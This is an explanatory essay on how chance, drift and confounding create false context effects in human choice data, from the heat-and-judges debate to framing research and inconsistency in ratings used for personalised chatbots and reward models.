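Most, but not all, of the evidence from other courts went against the original finding. Spamann found no effect of temperature in about 470,000 sentencing decisions by US federal judges. In *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions*, Evans and Siminski (2020) applied methods similar to the original study's to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales, Australia. They estimated that an extra 10°C (18°F) raised the chance of a guilty outcome by 0.07 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded increases above 0.28 points.

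A few of the study's alternative analyses did give significant results. Mood also had little room to affect the verdict in some of the cases, since about 16% were for drink-driving, where 99% of defendants were found guilty. But the study found no effect on the severity of punishments either, where courts usually have more discretion.

Two other studies support a link between heat and harsher outcomes. According to Roodman's summary, Behrer and Bolotnyy (2024) found that on days above 90°F, Texas courts dismissed fewer cases and gave longer sentences and higher fines to those convicted. *Temperature and Convictions* (Craigie, Taraz and Zapryanova, 2023) found that convictions in India were more likely at higher temperatures. Neither study has had as much scrutiny as the asylum paper. Heat could also affect police, witnesses or defendants, so even a real effect on verdicts need not come from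 the judge's mood.

Roodman then tested the parole finding on later hearings. In Heyes and Saberian's corrected analysis of 2012–15, the grant rate fell by 3.6 percentage points for every 10°F increase in temperature. Roodman applied the same analysis to 2016–19 and found a fall of only 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8. He acknowledges that he did not preregister this test.

He concluded that anyone persuaded by the original paper should return to their earlier view. In his view, the only viable explanation for all the results is "filtration", his term for anything that makes striking results more likely to reach readers. Filtration includes forking paths and the preferences of referees and journal editors, and it need not involve any intent to mislead. Heyes has co-written important studies of this problem.

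Roodman also saw signs that temperature might not have been the only candidate for the main finding. The analysis included six measures of weather and three of air pollution. In related studies, Heyes, Saberian and their colleagues had focused on pollution and adjusted for temperature, while the asylum paper focused on temperature and adjusted for pollution. Any of the nine measures could have become the main finding, though this doesn't prove that they tried them all.

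Roodman retells a 1957 spoof by LaMont Cole to show how much well-meant adjustments can distort results. Cole claimed to have measured a unicorn's metabolism every hour for five days, but the measurements were random numbers. He found no clear daily rhythm until he switched from a 24-hour cycle to a 23-hour one, supposedly to remove the moon's influence, and smoothed the result. The unicorn's metabolism then appeared to peak at 3 a.m.

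Roodman's verdict on the original evidence is persuasive, but it does not show that heat never affects judges. The Texas and Indian results remain, and no one has explained why the effect should appear in some courts and not others. At least one problem, the use of weather from the wrong Arlington, was a mistake rather than a forking path. But Roodman notes that the two can go together, because a researcher who has found the hoped-for result has less incentive to keep looking for errors.

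### Why the checks did not settle it

A placebo test can reveal some kinds of confounding, such as a seasonal trend that affects both temperature and decisions, but it is much less useful for ruling out chance. If the refusals in a sample happen to fall on hot days, shifting the temperatures by 100 days removes that correlation, just as it would remove one caused by a real effect. Roodman therefore gives successful placebo tests no weight in deciding between a real effect and filtered noise.

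Robustness tests can show that a finding does not depend on one arbitrary decision, but they mostly reuse the same cases. The original asylum result passed many such tests before the corrections undermined it. The revised result, which excludes Chinese applicants, also passed most of them.

The same problem would arise with Maya's evening gap of 14 points, which is due to chance. If the assistant checks the gap by leaving out a random 20 of her 200 choices, it will usually stay within two or three points of 14, however many times the assistant repeats the check. In 200 new choices, the gap would be as likely to favour long answers as short ones.

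## Which false context effects survive on new data?

A developer could remove chance findings like Maya's evening gap by holding back some of the data, fitting a model to the rest, and keeping only the context effects that improve its predictions of the held-back choices. But some false context effects improve those predictions too, and more data can make them look more certain. These false effects arise when moods and tastes drift slowly, when people differ in ways the log doesn't record, and when the options or wording people see depend on who they are.

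### Moods and tastes that drift

Suppose another user, Priya, compares a short answer with a long one every day for 200 days and rates how much better the short one was. The assistant also records her mood. Her mood drifts over several weeks, and so does her liking for short answers, as she gets to know a new subject. Neither affects the other. But if she happens to be cheerful during the weeks when she likes short answers, it will look as if cheerfulness makes her prefer them.

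The statistician G. Udny Yule described this problem in 1926 and called such results "nonsense correlations". *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) recounts his example, an apparent link between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical example from 2021, in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that the activity of 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Many of these correlations survived a strict correction for the number of tests, so the number of neurons Meijer tested does not fully explain them.

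The usual test of a correlation goes wrong because it treats each day as a separate piece of evidence. Let a₁ be the correlation between Priya's mood on one day and the next, and a₂ the same for her ratings. These are called autocorrelations. In the simplest kind of drift, they fade by a constant factor each day, so that readings k days apart have correlations of a₁ᵏ and a₂ᵏ. If mood and ratings are unrelated, the measured correlation between them then has a variance of roughly

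(1/n) × (1 + 2a₁a₂ + 2(a₁a₂)² + 2(a₁a₂)³ + …) = (1/n) × (1 + a₁a₂)/(1 − a₁a₂)

With independent readings, the variance would be 1/n. The n drifting readings are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n(1 − a₁a₂)/(1 + a₁a₂)

If both autocorrelations are 0.9, Priya's 200 ratings are equivalent to about 21 independent ratings (200 × 0.19/1.81). The usual test for 200 ratings flags any correlation stronger than about 0.14. But unrelated series like these typically have correlations of about 0.22 by chance, so the test would flag them about half the time instead of 5% of the time. Statisticians have studied this problem since M. S. Bartlett's 1935 work, and *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) develops a test for physiological signals.

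The loss is smaller when the ratings are noisy from day to day. If drift accounts for a fifth of the variation in Priya's ratings and the rest is fresh noise, the 200 ratings are worth about 74 independent ones. If only one of the two series drifts, the product a₁a₂ is zero and nothing is lost. So drift is harmless when an assistant picks its wording at random each day, and a drifting mood could not have made Maya's coin-toss choices any more misleading.

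As the autocorrelations approach 1, each extra reading adds less information. Two independent random walks, which have no tendency to return to a typical level, can remain strongly correlated however long the record is. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) examines the same problem in methods that compare ranks instead of raw values. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a strong correlation is better evidence of a real link when both series are irregular, because simple trends easily match each other.

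Holding back data often fails to expose drift. Suppose the developer holds back a random fifth of Priya's days. For a typical held-back day, the training data have a 96% chance of including the day before or the day after, when her mood and tastes were almost the same. The accidental match between mood and tastes therefore appears in both parts of the data, so a model that has learned it will predict the held-back ratings better.

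Harris tested this with simulated experiments of 200 trials each. The activity of ten brain cells drifted slowly, and a measure of behaviour varied independently of it. The usual significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations. When Harris held back random trials, in every simulation a model that used the brain activity predicted them better than one without it.

Holding back consecutive blocks of trials reduced false positives, but not enough. Brain activity still seemed to improve predictions in 92% of simulations when the behaviour drifted, and in 54% when it switched between two states every 50 to 70 trials. Training only on earlier trials reduced these figures to 61% and 1%. Harris counted any improvement, however small, as a false positive, and his signals drifted strongly, so the rates for mood logs could be lower.

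Harris calls a correlation between two series real only if it would hold across repeats of the whole experiment, not just across moments within one. By that standard, Priya's 200 days are closer to a single observation than to 200. Her false mood effect would probably survive on held-back days from the same months, but next year her mood and tastes could just as easily drift in opposite directions.

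### When the past only reveals who is choosing

Other false context effects can keep reappearing indefinitely. Suppose half of an assistant's users pick option A 80% of the time, the other half pick it 20% of the time, and no choice affects the next. Someone who has just picked A has an 80% chance of belonging to the group that likes A. The chance that their next choice is also A is therefore

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

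After a user picks B, the chance that they pick A next is only 32%. In the choice formula from the first section, the context effect of "picked A last time" would be estimated at about 1.5, although its true value is zero for every user. A million new users would show the same pattern, and a model that included this effect would predict their choices better than one that didn't.

The economist James Heckman called this "spurious state dependence". *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) defines true state dependence as the case where an experience changes a person's later preferences, prices or constraints, so that an otherwise identical person without that experience would later behave differently.

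Heckman explains the difference with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, puts it back and draws again. If the urns contain different mixtures, someone who draws a red ball is more likely to draw red again, but only because their urn probably has a larger share of red balls. Under true state dependence, drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn.

In another version, everyone starts with the same mixture, but after each draw some balls are swapped for new ones at random, whatever colour was just drawn. Past draws then help to predict the next few, though they don't affect them. Priya's log could show the same pattern. If she picks short answers 80% of the time in busy months and 20% in quiet ones, short answers will tend to follow short answers, even if picking one never makes her want another. Two people sharing an account could also produce this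 pattern.

Whether an intervention has lasting effects can depend on whether past experience changes people or only reflects how they already differed. A short-term policy that keeps people in work could have lasting benefits if unemployment itself makes them more likely to be unemployed later, but not if some people are just more prone to unemployment. Similarly, an assistant could change users' tastes by recommending A once if picking A makes them want it, but not if users merely differ in how much they like A.

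Heckman studied the employment of married women. Among women beyond childbearing age, past work made current work more likely, even after he allowed for very general hidden differences between the women. But methods that handled those differences badly "dramatically" overstated the effect. Among younger women, the effect of past work appeared weak.

A common remedy is to give each person their own baseline in the model, so that people are compared with themselves. This requires a long history for each person. If a user picks A in two of four choices, then for either A, only one of the other three choices is an A. On average, A will therefore follow A only a third of the time, even when every choice is independent. A personal baseline also assumes that the person's tastes are stable, so it would not remove the pattern created by Priya's busy and quiet months.

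Some history effects survive more careful analysis. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) studied why households tend to buy the same brand of packaged goods again. They modeled differences in taste between households flexibly, so that a poor description of those differences would not show up as inertia, and the inertia remained. They also found that gradual changes in tastes from one purchase to the next did not explain it.

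Price changes can help separate these explanations. If a household buys an unfamiliar brand only because it is on sale, the purchase is weak evidence about its tastes. If the household keeps buying that brand at full price, the first purchase probably affected the later ones. Even then, its preferences may not have changed, since buying the same brand saves the effort of comparing others. Dubé and colleagues considered this search explanation as well as loyalty.

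The log also lacks the choices a person made before installing the assistant, and those affect the first choices it records. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that popular ways of handling this missing history can distort the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The distortion is likely even with fairly long records.

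### When the options depend on the person

When different people see different options, a recorded context can also reveal who is choosing. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives the example of people choosing a pet. Cat people pick a dog 25% of the time, and dog people 75%. Nobody picks a fish, and offering one doesn't change anyone's choice.

But three-quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three-quarters of the dog people see a cat, a dog and a fish. Dog people make up three-quarters of the population. Among 1,600 people, the expected results are:

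| | Offered cat or dog | Offered cat, dog or fish |
|---|---|---|
| Cat people | 75 of 300 pick a dog | 25 of 100 pick a dog |
| Dog people | 225 of 300 pick a dog | 675 of 900 pick a dog |
| Everyone | 300 of 600 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

If everyone saw the same options, 62.5% would pick a dog, with or without the fish. From the bottom row alone, it looks as if the fish makes dogs more attractive, but this is because dog people are half of those who see two options and 90% of those who see three.

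A model that learned the false fish effect would predict held-back choices better, as long as the same kinds of people kept seeing the same options. If a shop then offered a fish to everyone, the model would wrongly predict that 70% would pick a dog.

Tomlinson and colleagues simulated choices by people who tended to see options they already liked. As they strengthened that tendency, several standard models got better at predicting held-back choices from the same process, but worse at predicting choices from randomly selected options.

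The same thing can happen with framing. If a service shows the words "quick answer" mainly to people who already like short answers, the wording will seem to create the preference. A personalised service may cause this confounding itself, because it chooses what to show people by predicting what they want.

Confounding can also enter chatbot training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that people often rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In their example, medical experts ask more niche questions than other users and are more likely to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model without information about who is asking could treat a niche question as making anyone want jargon.

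Confounding of this kind can produce any pattern of choice. Tomlinson and colleagues proved this by inventing a separate type of person for each possible set of options. Each type sees only that set and has fixed preferences that reproduce the choices observed from it. Three pets, for example, form seven possible sets, so seven types can reproduce any pattern of choice among them, even though no individual has a context effect.

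This proof uses an extreme case, since real services rarely match people to options so perfectly, but it means that we cannot tell from choices and options alone whether a context effect is real. Some patterns do rule out simpler explanations. If everyone had fixed preferences and saw options at random, adding a fish to the options could never make people more likely to pick a dog. When that happens in real data, either the context effect is real or the options depended on the person.

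### Models that search for context effects

In research on choice, "context" often means the other options on offer. The standard assumption is that adding an option does not change the relative chances of picking the others, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, relaxed it with the context-dependent random utility model, or CDM. In this model, every option can raise or lower the utility of every other:

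utility of x = the sum of u(x, z) over every other option z on offer

Here u(x, z) is the amount by which option z raises or lowers the appeal of option x. With six options, the CDM has 29 free parameters, while the standard model has five. When Seshadri and colleagues simulated choices with no context effects, their test detected a context effect slightly less than 5% of the time, so it guards well against chance findings. In surveys of how people in San Francisco travelled to work and to the shops, the test strongly rejected the standard model's assumption of no context effects.

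Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, proposed a model based on the features of the options, called the linear context logit (LCL). It gives each feature a weight that depends on the average features of everything on offer:

weights = θ + A × (average features of the options)

θ holds the basic weights, and A holds the context effects. In their restaurant example, a diner gives equal weight to fast service and good wine when the options have middling prices. Among fast-food restaurants, the weight on speed rises from 1 to 2 and the weight on wine falls to 0. Among expensive restaurants, the two weights are reversed.

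Tomlinson and Benson found that people booked more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had higher star ratings. Seeing luxury hotels might make people willing to spend more, or people who already intend to spend more may be shown more luxury hotels. Tomlinson and Benson note that their findings are correlations and suggest testing them with experiments.

The later paper by Tomlinson and colleagues showed how closely the two explanations can match. Suppose people's tastes on some feature have a variance of V. A recommender offers each person k items, which vary around that person's taste with a variance of W. The average of the items is then a clue to the person's taste, and the best guess of that taste gives the average a weight of

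A = V/(V + W/k)

If V and W are equal and there are ten items, A is about 0.91. An LCL with this value approximately describes the choices, even though everyone's tastes are fixed and the true context effect is zero. Longer lists make the false effect larger, because they reveal the person's taste more precisely. Tomlinson and colleagues also showed that the CDM is equivalent to a model with no context effects in which the options on offer substitute for missing facts about the person.

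Other models treat earlier choices as the context. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) adapts the CDM to measure how well each school fits with those a family has already ranked. The earlier choices may also reveal the family's fixed tastes, as in Heckman's urns. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a neural network that separates the effect of one rival option from the joint effects of two or more. This makes the patterns easier to interpret, but false effects can be just as easy to interpret.

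### Commuters and hotel guests

Tomlinson and colleagues re-examined the San Francisco surveys. When people could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. When they could also cycle, 83% drove alone. The difference is far too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it would be strange if being able to cycle made people want to drive.

The researchers who prepared the data worked out each person's options from their circumstances. For example, they counted walking as an option if the journey was under four miles, and driving if the person had a licence and a car in the household. The options therefore contained information about the people. Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether context effects still improved the models once the models included personal traits directly. They ran the same test on Expedia hotel searches, using facts such as the number of adults and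 children in the party.

The table shows how much context effects improved each model's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the choices:

| Data | Improvement without traits | Improvement with traits | p-value with traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, travel to work | 85 | 20 | 0.08 |
| San Francisco, travel to shops | 96 | 29 | 0.36 |
| Expedia hotels | 2,345 | 2,294 | Below 0.0000000001 |

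In San Francisco, the context effects were highly significant until the model included personal traits, when they were no longer significant. Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that confounding was the more likely explanation. This is a convincing warning about the original result, but it does not rule out real context effects. The p-value for travel to work is fairly low, and because personal traits largely determined the options, the effects of traits and options may be hard to separate.

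In the Expedia data, context effects remained highly significant and improved the model more than the traits did. These effects may be real, but unrecorded differences in taste could explain much of them, because the size of a party is a poor guide to whether its members care more about price or location.

### Two corrections and what they assume

One way to remove this confounding is to reweight the data, so that people who were unlikely to see a set of options count for more. Each choice gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that such a person would see those options. In the pet example, a cat person had a 3/4 chance of seeing two options, so each one who did gets a weight of 4/3. A dog person had only a 1/4 chance and gets a weight of 4. The share of people who pick a dog from two options is then

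(75 × 4/3 + 225 × 4) / (300 × 4/3 + 300 × 4) = 1,000/1,600 = 62.5%

The same calculation for three options also gives 62.5%, so the false fish effect disappears.

Reweighting assumes that the recorded traits account for any link between people's preferences and the options they saw. It also requires every kind of person to have some chance of seeing every set of options. The San Francisco data don't meet this requirement, because people in households without a car never have driving as an option. Very small probabilities are also a problem. If only 1% of cat people saw the fish, each one who did would count 100 times, so a few unusual choices could change the result.

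The other correction is regression, which includes the traits in the model of what people want. For pets, the model would estimate one set of preferences for cat people and another for dog people, and neither would depend on the fish. When regression works, it predicts individuals' preferences accurately, while reweighting only corrects the average. But it assumes that the recorded traits capture all the relevant differences in people's preferences, and that the model has the right form.

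Tomlinson and colleagues thought the assumption behind reweighting was more plausible for Expedia, because a party's size probably affects which hotels the site shows more than it explains the party's tastes. Reweighting weakened the strong context effects involving price but did not remove them. It also made people seem less averse to high prices. If Expedia shows people hotels that already suit them, many will pick the cheapest, which exaggerates how much price would matter in a random list. The researchers had to approximate the probability of each list from its average features, so some confounding may remain.

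Developers can combine the two corrections to get an estimate that is reliable if the assumptions behind either one hold, though it is usually noisier. For chatbots, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that different users almost never rate the same answers to the same prompt, so a reward model has to compare broader features, such as topic and tone. If every answer about work is formal, no amount of data can show whether people asking about work want formality.

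A developer who controls the wording in an app can record the probability that the app chose each wording and use those probabilities to reweight the data. Priya's moods have no such known probabilities because nobody assigned them, and the assistant is unlikely to have recorded everything that affected both how she felt and what she wanted.

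## How much do human preferences really vary with mood, framing and history?

Drift, confounding and chance can each make a person's preferences seem to depend on context when they don't. How much weight a value learner should give an apparent context effect also depends on how common and how large real ones are. Psychologists have looked for such effects for decades, often by assigning the context at random, and have recently repeated many well-known experiments with much larger samples.

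*Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* describes a project that replicated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. Most of the original studies began with a theory. An assistant that searches 30 context features usually has no theory, so an even smaller share of its findings is likely to be real.

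### Gains, losses and missing facts

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a problem that demonstrates a framing effect with strong support. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. In the gain wording, the certain programme saves 200 people, while the risky one has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss wording, 400 people die under the certain programme, while the risky one has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. The expected number of deaths is the same for both programmes in both wordings, but people choose the risky programme more often in the loss wording.

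In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested 1,697 US adults on four problems of this kind, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. People chose the risky option 23.8% of the time when the options were worded as gains and 47.5% when they were worded as losses. If one user's choices shifted by that much, an assistant could usually detect the shift in 200 choices.

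Part of the gap arises because the two wordings leave out different facts. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and "400 people will die" doesn't mention the survivors. DeKay varied which outcomes the descriptions included:

| What the descriptions mention | Risky choices, gain wording | Risky choices, loss wording | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 |
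| Every outcome of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 |
| Gain: good side of certain option, bad side of risky one. Loss: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 |
| Gain: bad side of certain option, good side of risky one. Loss: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

When the descriptions covered every outcome, the choice of words moved decisions by about 10 points. Earlier studies had typically found no effect in this case, but most were small. The last two rows show that the selection of facts can matter much more. A learner that recorded only "gain wording" or "loss wording" could find a huge effect, a modest one or a reversed one, depending on what else the descriptions mentioned.

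Under the usual wording, most choices in both versions were still for the certain option, so the frame changed the size of the majority but not which option was more popular. Each participant saw only one wording, and DeKay warns against assuming that differences between groups hold for individuals. A 24-point gap could mean that everyone becomes somewhat more willing to take the risk, or that about a quarter of people switch completely and the rest ignore the wording.

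The size of the framing effect also depends on who takes part. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023), in *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, gave identical questions to 6,438 people from ten online panels and one group of students. The effect was 0.96 standard deviations among participants from Prolific, a recruitment site for researchers, but only 0.31 among those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports a similar spread across five platforms. The effect there, measured by Cramér's V, ranged from 0.211 to 0.505, which would correspond to gaps of roughly 21 and 50 percentage points between frames if choices split evenly overall.

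### An effect that depends on numbers

The other options can also be part of the context. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect: when people choose between A and B, adding a third option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes more of them choose A. For example, a shopper might be torn between a cheap, basic toaster and an expensive, durable one. If the shop adds a third toaster that costs as much as the durable one but breaks sooner, the durable one may then look like the better buy.

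In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that the attraction effect may be limited to artificial descriptions in which every attribute is a number, such as a durability score of 7.2. The effect did not typically appear when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room from a photograph. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce it, only 11 of which reliably succeeded.

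Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect when people can't easily see that the added option is worse, or when they already know how they would trade one attribute against another. Itamar Simonson likewise objected that the failed studies had not met the conditions for a fair test. This defence is reasonable, but it means the effect depends on particular conditions. A learner might predict it when people compare tables of specifications, but should predict much less of it when they choose from photographs or between two chatbot answers.

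### Rain and life satisfaction

The evidence for mood effects is weaker than the evidence for framing effects, at least in studies that use the weather to study mood. In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people rated their lives less favourably on rainy days, but not when they were led to attribute their mood to the weather. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, points out that the study was very small and cites Lucas and Lawless (2013), who found no meaningful effect of weather on life satisfaction among more than a million people.

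Weather seems to have little effect even on mood. Yarkoni describes a study of 1,233 Germans that found only very small associations. Another, covering 10 million Facebook users in 100 US cities, found that rain reduced positive posts and increased negative ones, each by about 1%. As a graduate student, Yarkoni spent nearly two weeks looking for weather effects in the moods that thousands of LiveJournal users had reported. He divided the data in many ways, but the only effect he found was that people more often reported feeling "cold" when it was cold. He never published the result, so anyone reading only published work would have missed it.

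If weather barely changes mood, it can't change choices much through mood. If one standard deviation of extra warmth raised mood by 0.05 standard deviations, and one standard deviation of mood moved someone's choices by 10 points, the warmth would move those choices by only half a point. This is one reason to doubt that heat sways asylum judges by changing their mood.

Mood may still affect preferences despite this evidence. Weather is a poor stand-in for mood, and life satisfaction is a rating, not a choice between options.

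The average effect can also be near zero because individuals react strongly in opposite directions, one of the explanations Yarkoni considers. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend thinking about the distribution of individual effects before guessing their average. Suppose tiredness makes one user in ten 20 points more likely to choose a short answer, makes one in twenty 20 points less likely, and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is only 1 point, although 15% of users have an effect large enough to matter. Before seeing a user's data, a learner should treat no effect as the most likely case but allow some probability of a sizeable one.

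### Why everything cannot matter a lot

Psychologists have claimed that many small features of a situation strongly influence behaviour. Christopher Tosh, Andrew Gelman and colleagues proved several "piranha" theorems, which limit how many of these claims can be true at once. They are named for the idea that many large effects on the same outcome could not coexist, any more than piranhas could share a tank.

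The simplest version concerns p context features that are uncorrelated with one another. Let r₁ be the correlation between the first feature and a person's choice, r₂ the correlation for the next, and so on. Then

r₁² + r₂² + … + rₚ² ≤ 1

The square of a feature's correlation with choices is the share of the variation in choices that the feature accounts for. These shares can't add up to more than 100%, so at most 1/r² features can have a correlation at least as strong as r. For a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 11 features.

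Maya's log has 30 features. If a feature divides her choices in half, and she picks each answer about half the time, its correlation with her choices equals the difference in how often she picks a given answer in the two halves. Thirty uncorrelated features of equal importance could each have a true gap of at most 18 points, and only if together they completely determined her choices. If together they explained a tenth of the variation, each gap could be at most about 6 points. Even if some features mattered more than others, no more than five could then have true gaps of 14 points. If a learner finds large gaps for many uncorrelated features, most of those gaps are probably false or exaggerated.

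The limit is much looser when features are correlated with each other. If p features each have a correlation of at least r with the choice, the average correlation between features must be at least (pr² − 1)/(p − 1). For 30 features and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about 0.06. But the features would then partly measure the same thing, so the learner could not count them as 30 separate influences.

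Rare contexts can also have large effects while accounting for little of the total variation. A feature present for only 2% of Maya's choices could shift them by 50 points and still account for about 2% of the variation. The theorem rules out large effects from many common, independent features, but Maya could still want something quite different on the few days a year when she is ill.

### Does a failed replication mean there was no effect?

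An effect that fails to replicate may never have existed, or it may depend on a condition that differed the second time, which researchers call a moderator. A value learner has the same problem when a pattern in a user's choices appears in March but not in April, because the pattern may have been chance or the user's circumstances may have changed.

Many Labs 2 tested how much the setting matters by repeating 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries. *Kinds of Replication* reports that 15 findings replicated, while *Predicting replicability* counts 14. The laboratory or sample mostly made little difference to whether an effect appeared, and the effects that varied tended to be the larger ones. In the first Many Labs project, 36 research groups each repeated 13 studies, and *Psychology, replication & beyond* reports that variation between groups was absent, small or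 moderate in most cases.

These results make it harder to dismiss a failed replication by citing an unspecified difference between two towns, but they are weaker evidence about culture. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* accepts the first point but criticises Many Labs 2's broader conclusions about cultural differences. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* found that the project had little statistical power to detect such differences, though classifying cultures in other ways did not substantially change its conclusions.

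Christopher Bryan, Elizabeth Tipton and David Yeager argued the other side in 2021, when they called for a "heterogeneity revolution" in behavioural science. They expect the effects of most interventions to vary between people and settings, so they do not treat conflicting results as a sign that the original finding was false. They want researchers to sample different settings deliberately to find out where an effect holds. Projects like Many Labs may also understate how much effects vary, because they keep the procedure as similar as possible. *Under my umbrella* notes that estimates of this variation from direct replications are likely to be at the lower end.

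The differences between the panels that Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues studied are good evidence for moderators. The framing effect was three times as large on Prolific as on Mechanical Turk, but the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option, was larger on Mechanical Turk (0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 on Prolific). So neither panel simply had better participants. The researchers preregistered this reversal and found it again among 1,057 new people.

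Reasoning ability, attention, general knowledge, and experience with the problem partly explained why the effects differed in size between panels. Attentive people showed larger framing effects and smaller default effects, while experienced people showed the opposite. In the first study, accounting for these four measures reduced the differences between panels by 29% on average. In a later study, accounting for better measures reduced the overall differences by 80%.

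The researchers did not assign experience at random, so this result does not establish that experience with a problem, which is a kind of history, changes how people respond to framing. People who take hundreds of surveys may have differed from other people before their first survey, as in Heckman's urns.

Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues also tested whether people worry more about climate change on unusually warm days. They found no effect on average and no sign that the effect differed between panels, but the test was weak because temperatures varied little during the study.

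The two sides disagree less about the data than about how to interpret them. Effects that are near zero on average tend to stay near zero from one sample to the next, while strong effects can vary several-fold. A learner should therefore be sceptical of a mood effect that keeps vanishing in new groups. But these projects compare averages, so they don't show how much individuals differ. If every laboratory has the same mix of people who react in opposite ways, the reactions cancel out and every laboratory finds an average effect near zero.

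### How often people contradict themselves

Any context effect in AI training data has to be distinguished from ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbot answers, ten participants returned after three days and compared the same pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, that difference could easily be chance.

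A stable preference is enough to explain this much inconsistency. If someone picks their favourite answer with probability p each time, and the choices are independent, the chance of choosing the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

Leaving aside ties, the two answers match 68% of the time when p is 0.8. So a person with a fairly strong preference, unaffected by context, would contradict themselves about a third of the time. An assistant that had recorded their mood on both days could find plausible but false explanations for many of these reversals.

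Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should ask whether a rating reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of response, with these examples from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot conversations:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One person's ratings of the same exchange |
|---|---|---|
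| Non-attitude | No real preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever seems important | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

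They also propose four checks. Temporal consistency means rating the same item similarly at different times, and framing consistency means rating different wordings of the same request similarly. Order consistency means choosing the same answer when the two options swap places. Cross-item consistency means taking a coherent position across related questions. None of these checks would reveal that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

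In PRISM, when one person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). A much broader comparison in the same paper gives 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as similar. Of 44 exact repeats with large differences, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases and rest on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly have a preference about.

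### When wording changes the rating

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of these prompts they considered equivalent. About 17% of the time, one person's ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, someone rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

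The averages suggest that not all such differences are framing effects. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other, so wording seems to have shifted the group's ratings. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app had nearly identical averages of 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, some rating the first higher and others the second. Some of these people may have reacted to the wording in their own way, or their ratings may have been noisy. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

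Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives 11.3% for that filter. They repeatedly drew five raters and compared the majority verdict with and without filtering. Keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together.

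Their measure of inconsistency for this test compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But the prompts deliberately range from harmless to harmful, so someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones within a theme can look inconsistent. Raters who were more consistent by this measure gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the less consistent raters could therefore leave a stricter, less varied group without making the verdicts more accurate.

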